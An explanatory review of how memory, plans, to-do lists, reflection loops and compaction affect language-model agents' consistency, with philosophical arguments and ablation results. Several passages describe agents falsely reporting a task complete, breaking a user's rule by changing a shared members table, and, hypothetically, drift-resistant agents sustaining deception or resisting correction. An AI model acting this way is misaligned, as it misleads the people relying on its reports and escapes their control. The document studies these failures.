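# Whether memory, task lists and planners make language-model agents more consistent

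## How agents use memory, plans and progress files, and what consistency means

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug opens files, edits them, runs the tests and repeats this until the tests pass. Over long jobs, agents go wrong in ways that a single answer would not reveal. They drift from the assignment, contradict what they did an hour earlier, or stop halfway and report success. The usual remedy is to give the agent a written plan, a to-do list or a file of notes to work from. Whether these aids make an agent more consistent depends on how they work and on what "consistent" means, since people use the word in several different senses.

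### The loop and the context window

Ordinary software runs the agent's loop. That software, together with the standing prompts, memory, plans and tools around the model, is the scaffold (many developers call it a harness). The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is typical. It first loads the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the list of tools. Then it assembles the conversation so far and sends everything to the model. The model either gives a finished answer, which ends the loop, or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation has grown too long, and then assembles and sends everything again. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use this kind of loop as their main structure.

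All of this passes through the context window, the text a model can read at one time, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps nothing between calls. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) describes the core model as stateless and notes that it "only sees the current input". An agent appears to recall its last step because the scaffold has pasted that step back into the context window.

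That works until the window fills up, which can happen quickly. In a worked example from *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a research agent has to read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or roughly 329,000 tokens in total, before it writes anything. Recall also gets worse as the window fills, an effect developers call context rot, so problems start before the window is full.

A new session starts with an empty window, into which the scaffold puts the system prompt and the user's new message. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, engineers at the AI company Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Files that the agent edited remain on the disk. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that also keeps a permanent log of every event, stored outside the window. But a log affects the next action only if something loads part of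 it into the window. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents carry nothing over from one run to the next.

### The aids

External memory is information stored outside the context window and read back into it later. A progress file is a form of external memory where an agent records what is done and what remains, for use in later sessions. In a reflection loop, the agent writes a criticism of its own attempt, then tries again with that criticism in its context. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so the agent can continue. These aids differ mostly in who writes the text and when it returns to the context window.

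| Aid | What the text contains | Who writes it, and when | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Facts, findings, preferences, past events | The agent during work, or a separate process between sessions | When the agent or the scaffold fetches it |
| Designer's plan | Fixed stages or working rules | A person, before the run | At every call, in the standing prompt |
| Agent's own plan | Steps towards the goal | The agent, before acting, with later revisions | As long as the plan stays in the window |
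| To-do list | Items with a status, open or done | The agent, at the start and after each item | When the agent updates the list or the scaffold shows it again |
| Reflection loop | Criticism of an attempt | The agent, after the attempt | During the next attempt |
| Progress file | Work done, work remaining | The agent, at milestones or the end of a session | At the start of the next session |
| Compaction | A shortened history | Usually the same model, when the window is nearly full | At once, and at every call after that |

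Even within a single row, systems differ in who writes the memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a folder of files and a standing instruction to look there before doing anything else, on the assumption that the context window "might be reset at any moment". The working agent decides what to note down. Rombaut found that the coding agent Codex CLI instead uses a background process to extract memories from past sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheduled process called "dreaming". Many coding agents also load an instruction file that the user wrote and the agent never changes. An agent's own notes can preserve its misunderstandings, whereas the main risk with a user's file is that it is out of date or incomplete.

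Plans and to-do lists overlap, but a plan breaks the goal into steps and a list records which steps are finished. The agent can ignore either one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) pairs planning with verification, which checks that the goal has been met before the agent declares completion. It notes that the agent may not carry out the plan, and that the check may come after much wasted work. An engineer at Anthropic who built a planning agent told it to keep its plans high-level, because a wrong technical detail would cause errors in everything built on it.

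Compaction happens to agents whether or not anyone thinks of it as an aid. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When the conversation fills some fraction of the window, typically 90 to 95%, the scaffold asks the model to summarise its work, discards the old conversation and starts a fresh context from the summary. The model has to write the summary before it knows what the next request will be, which is a central point of *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Each later compaction builds on the previous summary, so a lost detail does not come back unless it also exists somewhere else. Before compacting, some scaffolds clear only old tool results, leaving a placeholder so that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the data. Others do a context reset, which clears the window completely and starts a new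 agent from a handover document.

### One task over three sessions

Suppose a small library manages its loans with a program its volunteers wrote. The librarian asks a coding agent to add a waiting list. Members should be able to queue for a book that is out. They should get an email when it comes back and lose their place if they do not collect it within three days.

Without aids, the first session goes well. The agent reads the code, builds the queue and starts on the emails. It asks exactly when the three days end, and the librarian says at closing time on the third day. The next morning the librarian opens a new session and types "please carry on with the waiting list". The agent finds the queue in the code and works out most of what it is for. It finds no record of the conversation about closing time, so it sets the limit at 72 hours. It also overlooks the unfinished email code and writes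 a second version. In the third session the agent starts the program, sees a queue and a working email, and reports that the feature is complete. But the program never removes anyone from the queue, because the agent didn't get as far as writing that part in any session.

The agent can also do the same job with aids. The designer's plan, in the standing prompt, tells it to take one feature at a time and to mark each complete only after trying it in the running program (Anthropic's documentation recommends much the same routine). In the first session, the agent writes its own plan and turns it into a five-item to-do list. Before the session ends, it writes a progress file recording that the queue is done, that the emails are half done in a named file, and that places expire at closing time. It starts the second session by reading that file, so it finishes the existing email code instead of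 starting over. When a test fails, the reflection loop produces a short diagnosis that the code compared times in two different time zones, and the next attempt succeeds. Late in the session, the context window fills and compaction replaces the record of the morning's work with a half-page summary. In the third session, the agent reads the progress file, finds "expiry" still open, builds it, tests it and closes the list.

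These aids act at different points in an agent's work. A progress file carries information from one session to the next, while compaction lets a single session continue. Reflection matters only between attempts. A to-do list helps prevent the agent from stopping early, because an open item contradicts the claim that everything is finished.

### What "consistent" can mean

Consistency can mean keeping to the assigned goal. Goal drift happens when an agent's behaviour moves away from that goal, as when the library agent starts tidying old code near the queue and spends the afternoon on it. Drift is hard to catch while it happens because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* observes, it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

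Another meaning of consistency is not contradicting oneself. The agent contradicts itself when it says "closing time" on Monday and programs 72 hours on Tuesday. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies models playing human characters, uses three separate checks for this kind of consistency. The first compares each line of dialogue with the character and task in the prompt, the second compares it with every earlier line, and the third uses diagnostic questions to test whether the model's stated beliefs have changed. A model could pass the second check but fail the first if it departed from its instructions in the same way throughout.

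Consistency can also mean finishing the task. Abandonment is stopping, or declaring success, before the task is finished. It can happen without drift or contradiction, as it did in the third session, where the agent was still working on the right thing when it stopped.

Another kind of consistency is run-to-run consistency, which is how alike the outcomes are when the same agent is given the same task several times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in ten runs out of ten scores 1, nine out of ten gives 0.64, and five out of ten gives 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. The paper also measures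 whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether its costs vary.

Doing the same thing each time on the same task is a narrow kind of consistency. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) distinguishes it from working in a similar way on different tasks. Some agents in the study repeated themselves fairly well on one task but showed no stable approach across many. The study's measure uses features such as how often an agent searches, edits and runs tests, so it describes working habits. Two agents with identical habits could be pursuing different goals.

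The last meaning of consistency is keeping preferences and promises across sessions. A user who says "always put the day before the month" expects the agent to still do so next week, and a user who has been told "I'll ask you before I send any real emails" expects that promise to hold too. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses the idea from the philosophy of language that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot carry it out. An agent without memory that says it will remember something has made a defective promise, however well it behaves for the rest of the conversation.

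### Tracking a task and being coherent as an agent

Most of the aids help with task tracking, which means keeping a correct record of one task's steps, state and remaining work. Agent-level coherence is broader, and means holding the same goals, limits and commitments across tasks and sessions and under different pressures, including where no record states them.

An agent can stay consistent with its goal and earlier work but still break a rule it was given. Suppose the librarian's opening message had also told the agent not to change the members table, because the county's billing software reads it too. The agent obeys in the first session, while the rule is in its context window. But its progress file lists only features, so the rule isn't recorded there. In the second session, the agent needs to store whether each member prefers email or text messages, so it adds a column to the members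 table, tests it and marks the item as done. The progress file is accurate, but the change breaks the billing software. Salle and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. The goal and the work survived on disk, but the summaries left out some rules that had appeared only in the conversation.

Writing the rule into the file would probably be enough for this job. But suppose that a month later the librarian asks for changes to the events calendar, which the county's website also uses. An assistant who had internalized the first rule would ask before changing the calendar, while an agent that follows the rule only when a file states it might not. We can't distinguish the two by observing good behaviour while the file is open.

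Even when an agent's record is complete, some of what it stores may not be active. Perrier and Bennett count a commitment as active only if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. They point out that a goal and a rule can each be active at some step without both being active at the same step. Such an agent can state its goal and its rule correctly when asked about each, and still choose an action when only the goal is active. They call this the difference between "talking like a stable self" and "being organized like one". Having both in the context window is only a minimum requirement, since a model can read a rule and still break it.

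### Why the question bears on AI risk, and how researchers study it

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume a system that keeps a goal over time, despite obstacles and changing circumstances. Those arguments apply less directly to agents that cannot do this, and they apply sooner if a folder of notes is enough to make it possible. Consistency could reduce some risks and increase others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) points out that outside pressure could push a drift-prone agent into harmful actions, but that a drift-resistant agent might be better able to sustain a deception and harder to correct.

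The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component and measure what changes. They can isolate the effect of a plan or a memory store, though only for the models and tasks tested. Comparisons of finished products provide much weaker evidence because the products usually differ in both model and scaffold. Some experiments plant errors in the context to test for self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when the context contains its own earlier ones. Others tempt an agent away from its assigned goal over a long simulation, check summaries line by line for missing rules, run one task many times, or give weak and strong models the same task. Tests of personal assistants track preferences across sessions. Long simulations and developers' reports come closest to real use, but they tend to change several things together, which makes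 it hard to tell which aid caused the effect.

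## Arguments on whether written records can make a model a coherent agent

Some philosophers think that sentences stored in a file of notes can serve as a language-model agent's beliefs, desires and plans if the software uses them in the right way. Others think that, even under ideal conditions, the file only gives the model more text to continue. The two positions imply different behavior when an agent's notes are incomplete or wrong, and experiments can test which behavior occurs.

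### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most direct argument in favour in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They describe a language agent as a language model plus files of ordinary sentences. The agent uses the model to summarise what it observes and stores the summary among its beliefs. It then uses the model to produce a plan from its stored beliefs and desires, and stores the plan too. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), a stored sentence is a belief or a desire because of the role the software gives it. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini specify that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in memory with the same content, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that".

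Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is an agent in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect these conversations without the goal.

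They also think a written goal helps an agent tell ends from means. Langosco and colleagues used rewards to train an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with few chests and many keys, the AI pursued keys as well as open chests. An agent with the written goal of opening chests should collect only as many keys as it needs, because the model understands what keys are for. Designers could also write limits into the goal, such as "Do not harm humans".

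The party example shows that one sentence can organise a lot of behaviour, but good task tracking would produce the same behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim about keys is a prediction, since they did not test a language agent in the chest game.

They also consider the worry that the model might have aims of its own and include them in the plans it writes. They reply that the model has no information that its answers are driving an agent. And because its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, it could pursue a long-term scheme only by writing it into the memory, where people could read it. The first part of this reply is out of date, since developers now routinely state in the model's standing prompt that it has tools and a memory folder. The second part depends on somebody reading the files.

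### Plans as commitments

A stored plan could be no more than information, but a person's plan also rules options out, as the philosopher Michael Bratman explained in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). People decide things in advance because thinking takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Ruling options out helps with both. For example, Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. His plan to meet a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare a taxi and a bus.

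This works only if the agent does not readily reconsider its plan. Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention". Suppose someone sets out for the theatre and learns on the way about a string quartet concert. They might prefer the concert if they reconsidered. But reconsidering could disrupt other arrangements that depend on the original plan, so it can be reasonable to carry on to the theatre anyway. Some news does force people to reconsider, such as learning that the plan has become impossible.

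*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes ways to carry out existing plans, and another proposes responses to changes in the world. A compatibility filter then removes options that conflict with the agent's plans, and the agent weighs the rest. An override lets some incompatible options through when they matter enough to reopen the plan. If the library agent worked this way, the filter would reject spending an afternoon tidying old code, but a bug that was deleting members' records would trigger the override. An imperfect filter can still be useful. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" when it lets through options that conflict with the plan and "clogged" when it blocks options that don't.

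On this account, a record would make an agent more coherent if it worked as a commitment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the same standard to current AI systems, and counts them as more agentic when lasting commitments guide their choices and change in response to feedback. But sceptics can also draw on the theory. Bratman and colleagues distinguish plans an agent has adopted from recipes it only knows about, and a plan file could be either. Their design also had a separate mechanism for filtering options, whereas an agent with a plan file usually relies on the model to read the plan and rule options out itself. And Bratman thinks that people mostly keep to their plans out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider, and a written plan does not include those habits.

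### The role-play view

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. The chatbot's designers put a description of a helpful assistant at the top of the context, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. The model doesn't pick one character in advance, since many fit the text so far and each new line rules some of them out.

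In a game of twenty questions, a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot never chooses an object and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

The paper is about chatbots built on base models, which have had no further training to act as assistants, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the view applies to models that have had that training. Still, the view extends naturally to an agent's files. A line such as "Goal: build the waiting list" gives the model a part to play, and the model plays it for as long as the rest of the context supports it. In a chat, the conversation can extend or overwrite the role described in the opening prompt. Hours of error messages and abandoned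 fixes might do the same to the role described in a goal file.

Defenders of records have a good reply in one of the paper's footnotes, which suggests that the chatbot could write down its object in a hidden monologue at the start of the game and then stick to it. A goal file could do the same for a goal. But a record fixes only the details written in it. A chatbot that has written "teapot" will name a teapot every time, but if asked the teapot's colour, it may still make up a different answer on each run.

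Another reply draws on a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Berger and Dung (2026) discuss in *Mask or Mind*. The proposal depends on how "sticky" a character is, meaning how consistently the model behaves as the character would. On this proposal, a model that always behaves that way has the character's beliefs and desires, at least in the sense that matters for predicting it. Files might make a character stickier by putting the same goals in front of the model every session. On the empirical question of how sticky models already are, Berger and Dung cite work by Lu and colleagues in which a model's internal markers of the assistant character persisted through coding and writing tasks but drifted in conversations about philosophy or emotions.

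A defender of the role-play view can answer that the difference lies inside the model. Berger and Dung describe an experiment by Gilg that used a probe, a tool that reads a pattern in a model's internal activity. The pattern seemed to track how much the model liked a task. It was strong for mathematics and weak for writing phishing emails when the assistant character was active, but strong for phishing when an "evil" character was active. If the probe measures something like desire, the desire seems to belong to the character.

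### The same model has to use the record

A separate objection applies whether or not models play characters. Suppose the library agent's progress file this time includes the rule against changing the members table. To obey it, the agent has to read the rule, accept that it still applies, recognise that adding a column counts as a change, and find another way to store the data. The same model whose lapses made the file necessary has to do all of this. Adding a note that says "always check the rules" doesn't help much, because the model has to apply that note too. *Empty Commitments* cites a study in which agents broke instructions about how to work even after accepting them.

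The best reply is that remembering a rule and applying it are different abilities. A model that has lost a detail from 300 steps ago may still use it correctly when it appears on the screen. Pilots use checklists for much the same reason, and needing one doesn't mean a pilot can't fly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that human planning also depends on connections between neurons that nobody can interpret, yet people still have plans. They also suggest outside checks, such as having the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan, or having a second model grade each plan and block dangerous ones. But the ten copies could all miss the same problem, and the second model also has to understand the rule.

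Part of this dispute is about what counts as the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count the whole system of model, files and software, so in their view a check by another component makes the agent itself more coherent. Someone asking about the model alone will say that it is no more coherent than before. If a developer moved the same model to a scaffold without the files and checks, the new system would lack the added coherence.

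### Why experiments score behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance predicts from physical laws, and *Grokking the Intentional Stance* illustrates it with a rock sliding down a slope. The design stance ignores the physics and predicts from the system's design, as when a programmer expects the library agent to load its progress file because the scaffold always does that first. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The librarian takes this stance when she expects the agent to finish the emails next because it wants a working waiting list and believes the emails are half done.

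Dennett held that if we can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the "intentional stance"), it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that he excludes thermometers by requiring that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. They think language agents meet this requirement, and that most other theories of belief would also count them as believers. But their safety argument works equally well if the agents only behave as though they had beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the question of whether models really have beliefs by using the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which apply to anything whose behaviour people can usefully interpret as if it had beliefs and desires.

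Many experimenters likewise record whether the agent changed the members table and leave open whether it believed it was allowed to. One reason is that the change breaks the billing software whatever the agent believed. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent has access to email or bank accounts, its role-played actions have real consequences. Another reason is that inner states are hard to identify. Berger and Dung point out that a good role-player will, by definition, behave much like the character it plays, and that an internal sign of a belief might only represent what the character believes. Some researchers still look for inner states. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) searches a model's internal activity during coding for a representation of its current sub-goal that stays the same when the surface form of the code changes.

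Both sides can explain why an agent behaves well with a correct record in view, so scoring that behaviour does not show which side is right. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to leave something out of the record, put something false in it, or give the agent a reason to ignore it.

### What each view predicts

| Situation | If records make the agent coherent | If records only help it track the task |
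|---|---|---|
| The record lists the work | It finishes the work | It finishes the work |
| A case comes up that the record omits | It works out what its goal requires | It treats the case as unrestricted |
| Someone has corrupted an entry | It notices the conflict and checks | It acts on the entry |
| The record contains a limit as well as next steps | It keeps the limit while taking the steps | It takes the steps and breaks the limit |
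| A tempting side task appears | It carries on unless the new information matters | It may take up the side task |

Finishing the listed work doesn't distinguish the two views, even though it is the easiest thing to measure.

The prediction about omitted cases follows from Bratman's point that plans start out incomplete and people fill them in to fit their other plans and beliefs. An agent could still handle an omitted case well because of the model's general training, with the record contributing nothing. A fair test would therefore compare two agents whose files contain different goals and check whether they choose differently in a case that neither file mentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an extreme example of an omitted case, in which an agent mining the seabed out of contact with people discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might well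 keep mining, but say that a person might too.

Corrupting an agent's records is an informative test of its coherence only when something else the agent can see contradicts the corrupted entry. If an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory, then changing a sentence changes a belief, and a perfectly coherent agent would act on the new one. But if the emails are marked as working in the progress file and recorded as failing in the test log, an agent that keeps its beliefs consistent should investigate.

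Following limits is a harder test for an agent than carrying out next steps. An open item on a list prompts the agent to act, but nothing prompts it to recall a rule about the members table, which matters only when the agent is about to break it. The experimenter also has to make sure the rule is still in the context window, because summaries sometimes drop limits.

For side tasks, Berger and Dung suggest varying the stakes separately from the cues about what sort of character is speaking. An agent that acts on its own goals should respond mainly to the stakes, and a role-player mainly to the cues. An experimenter could also give the agent a history in which another agent has already strayed from the same goal. A coherent agent should return to the goal, while one that only continues the text should keep straying.

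## The first agents with memory, plans and reflection, 2023 to 2024

Most of the aids in use today descend from five research systems that appeared between late 2022 and late 2023. Their builders ran the first ablations of records and plans. The models in these systems are now obsolete, and later tests have shown that some of the findings, especially those on reflection loops, hold in fewer cases than first reported.

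### ReAct: thoughts between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, describes an early form of the agent loop in which a model writes "thoughts" as well as taking actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context for later steps. It might split the goal into parts, note that one part is done, or suggest where to look for an object such as a lamp. The model, Google's PaLM, had no extra training for this and copied the pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt.

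Yao and colleagues tested ReAct without its thoughts by deleting them from the worked examples and keeping the actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best prompt with thoughts completed 71% of 134 games and the best without them completed 45%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. In ALFWorld, the agent without thoughts failed to break goals down properly or lost track of the state of the game, so the thoughts seem to have helped with task tracking. They helped less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of a model that reasoned without searching, and it sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

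*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It attributes the performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test tasks, and finds that changes as small as replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt it.

### Generative Agents: scored memories and daily plans

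Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built Smallville, the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party. Each of its 25 residents has a memory made up of dated sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty". When a resident has to act, the software scores every sentence:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is formed (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date). Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales each number to between 0 and 1, adds them, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the context window.

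"Reflection" in this system means drawing general conclusions from memories rather than criticising a failed attempt. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model reads its latest 100 memories and proposes three questions they could answer. It retrieves memories relevant to each question and writes conclusions, such as that a student called Klaus is dedicated to his research. The system stores these conclusions with the other memories.

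The model plans each resident's day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a resident named Klaus would eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and one o'clock. If a resident sees something that calls for a reaction, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents, asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were, and converted the rankings into ratings on a scale designed for video game players. The full system scored 29.89, compared with 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without any memory. Answers that crowd workers wrote in character scored 22.95.

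All the ablated versions answered from memories that the full system had built up over two game days. Park and colleagues did this because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. The ratings therefore cover only what agents said in interviews, not how they would have acted without plans. The agents' behaviour in the town was less consistent than their interview answers. The party invitation reached 12 of the other 24 residents, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, four said they were interested but had not planned to go that day.

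### Voyager: a library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and stores working programs, rather than events, in a library. GPT-4 reads the overall goal (to discover as many diverse things as possible), the agent's situation and the tasks it has completed or failed, then proposes a task. The software fetches the five most relevant programs from the library, GPT-4 writes a new program, and the game runs it. GPT-4 then revises the program using error messages and game messages, such as a note that the agent needs seven more iron ingots. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the state of the game to judge whether the task is complete. If it is, the software adds the program to the library. After four failed rounds, the agent asks for a different task.

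Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds. When Wang and colleagues replaced its choice of tasks with a random order, the number of items fell by 93%. Removing the check that a task was complete reduced the number by 73%, and without the skill library progress levelled off in the later stages. The 93% figure overstates the value of planning because a random order includes tasks that are impossible at that stage, so the comparison measures the damage from a bad plan.

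The library also helped in a new world, where the agent took an average of 19 rounds to make a diamond pickaxe with it and 36 without it. But these comparisons rest on three runs each. The library held only methods, while the goal came from the prompt, which GPT-4 read every time it chose a task. The experiment therefore did not test whether the agent would keep the goal without that reminder.

### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the context window

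*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) manages the context window in the way an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. The window holds fixed instructions, a small notepad that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then copy important facts to the notepad or to outside storage. When it is full, the software removes a large block of messages and puts a summary at the front of the queue. The removed messages stay in a database that the model can search.

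Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on conversations between two people over five sessions. In a sixth session, one speaker asked about something from an earlier session. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of these questions correctly without MemGPT and 92.5% with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%.

The version without MemGPT was given only a summary of the earlier sessions, which left out details. Giving it the whole conversation would have been a fairer comparison, and was probably possible. Five sessions of about a dozen messages come to roughly 60, and Packer and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's window could hold about 140. They call this a test of consistency, but it scores the recall of single facts, so an agent could pass it and still contradict its own promises.

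### Reflexion: criticism kept for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known reflection loop. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model reads the attempt and its score and writes down what went wrong. The software keeps the last one to three criticisms, resets the environment and lets the actor try again. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but couldn't find the lamp. Its reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and the next attempt succeeded.

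Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games within 12 attempts. Its evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. A comparison agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Reflexion also beat its baselines on HotpotQA, but there the software checked each answer against the correct one and signalled whether the agent should try again.

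The most informative ablation used 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With Reflexion, the model wrote and ran its own tests, reflected on the failures and revised the program, and it solved 68%. It solved 60% with tests but no reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. Eight percentage points is only four problems here, but a result from a larger Python benchmark is consistent with their explanation. Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4 on that benchmark, where programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 16% of the time.

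### Why an outside signal makes the difference

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated several self-correction experiments with and without access to the correct answers. When the software used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-4's score on HotpotQA rose from 49% to 59%. When the model decided for itself, its score fell to 43% after two rounds. On school mathematics problems, its score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the answers and fell to 89.0% without them. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions, also without the answers, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

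Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of answers right at first. Revision then fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The new score is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

so revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *as*. At 95.5% there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one, and the model has to be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the software stops the loop at each correct answer, *s* is zero and further attempts cannot lower the score, even if they are guesses.

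A test result can also give the model information it did not have. If the library agent rereads its expiry code, it may overlook the time-zone mistake again, but a failing test shows it that a member lost their place an hour early. Rereading can still help when the answer is in the text and easy to check, but the model has to check it correctly.

Extra attempts help on their own, which makes it hard to tell how much reflection adds. Huang and colleagues compared a majority vote among a model's independent answers with a method in which copies of the model debate the answer. When each method used nine answers, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%.

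### Reflection on models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models can correct themselves without outside help on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on reviewing their own answers. The largest gains came on logic puzzles where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of harder multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, a net loss of half a percentage point. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained only about one point on those questions.

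Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models have less to fix or already correct themselves while reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses a less hopeful explanation, that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which rereading often misses.

Training models to reason at length hasn't removed the problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections such models write before answering left the model's existing answer unchanged. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised scores on an open-ended task, but 85% of the reflection attempts repeated the original type of failure, and reasoning models gained no more than other models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) concludes that on tasks with right answers, revision without new information amounts to generating another answer.

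Outside feedback remains more useful, though models differ in how well they use it. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms on a second attempt with feedback, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 33.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's did not improve. Some of these gains may come from the second attempt alone. Feedback can also prompt harmful changes. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), coding agents repeated tasks with feedback, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 95% of the checks on existing functions in its second round but 90% in its third.

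*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reflection from the effect of extra attempts. Both versions of the agent had up to six attempts and stopped at the first success, but only one carried reflections from one attempt to the next. MiniWoB, one of the two benchmarks, consists of short computer-control tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved by retrying without memory | Solved with Reflexion |
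|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be chance, but reflection lowered both scores for GLM-4.7-FlashX. Bai and colleagues also reran two of the original Reflexion tests with GPT-4o mini. On HotpotQA, the agent ended at 49% with reflections and 50% without them. Plain retries corrected 14 of the 64 failed questions, whereas they had corrected none in Shinn and colleagues' experiment. On ALFWorld, the agent reached 76.1% when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the software hid them a quarter of the time.

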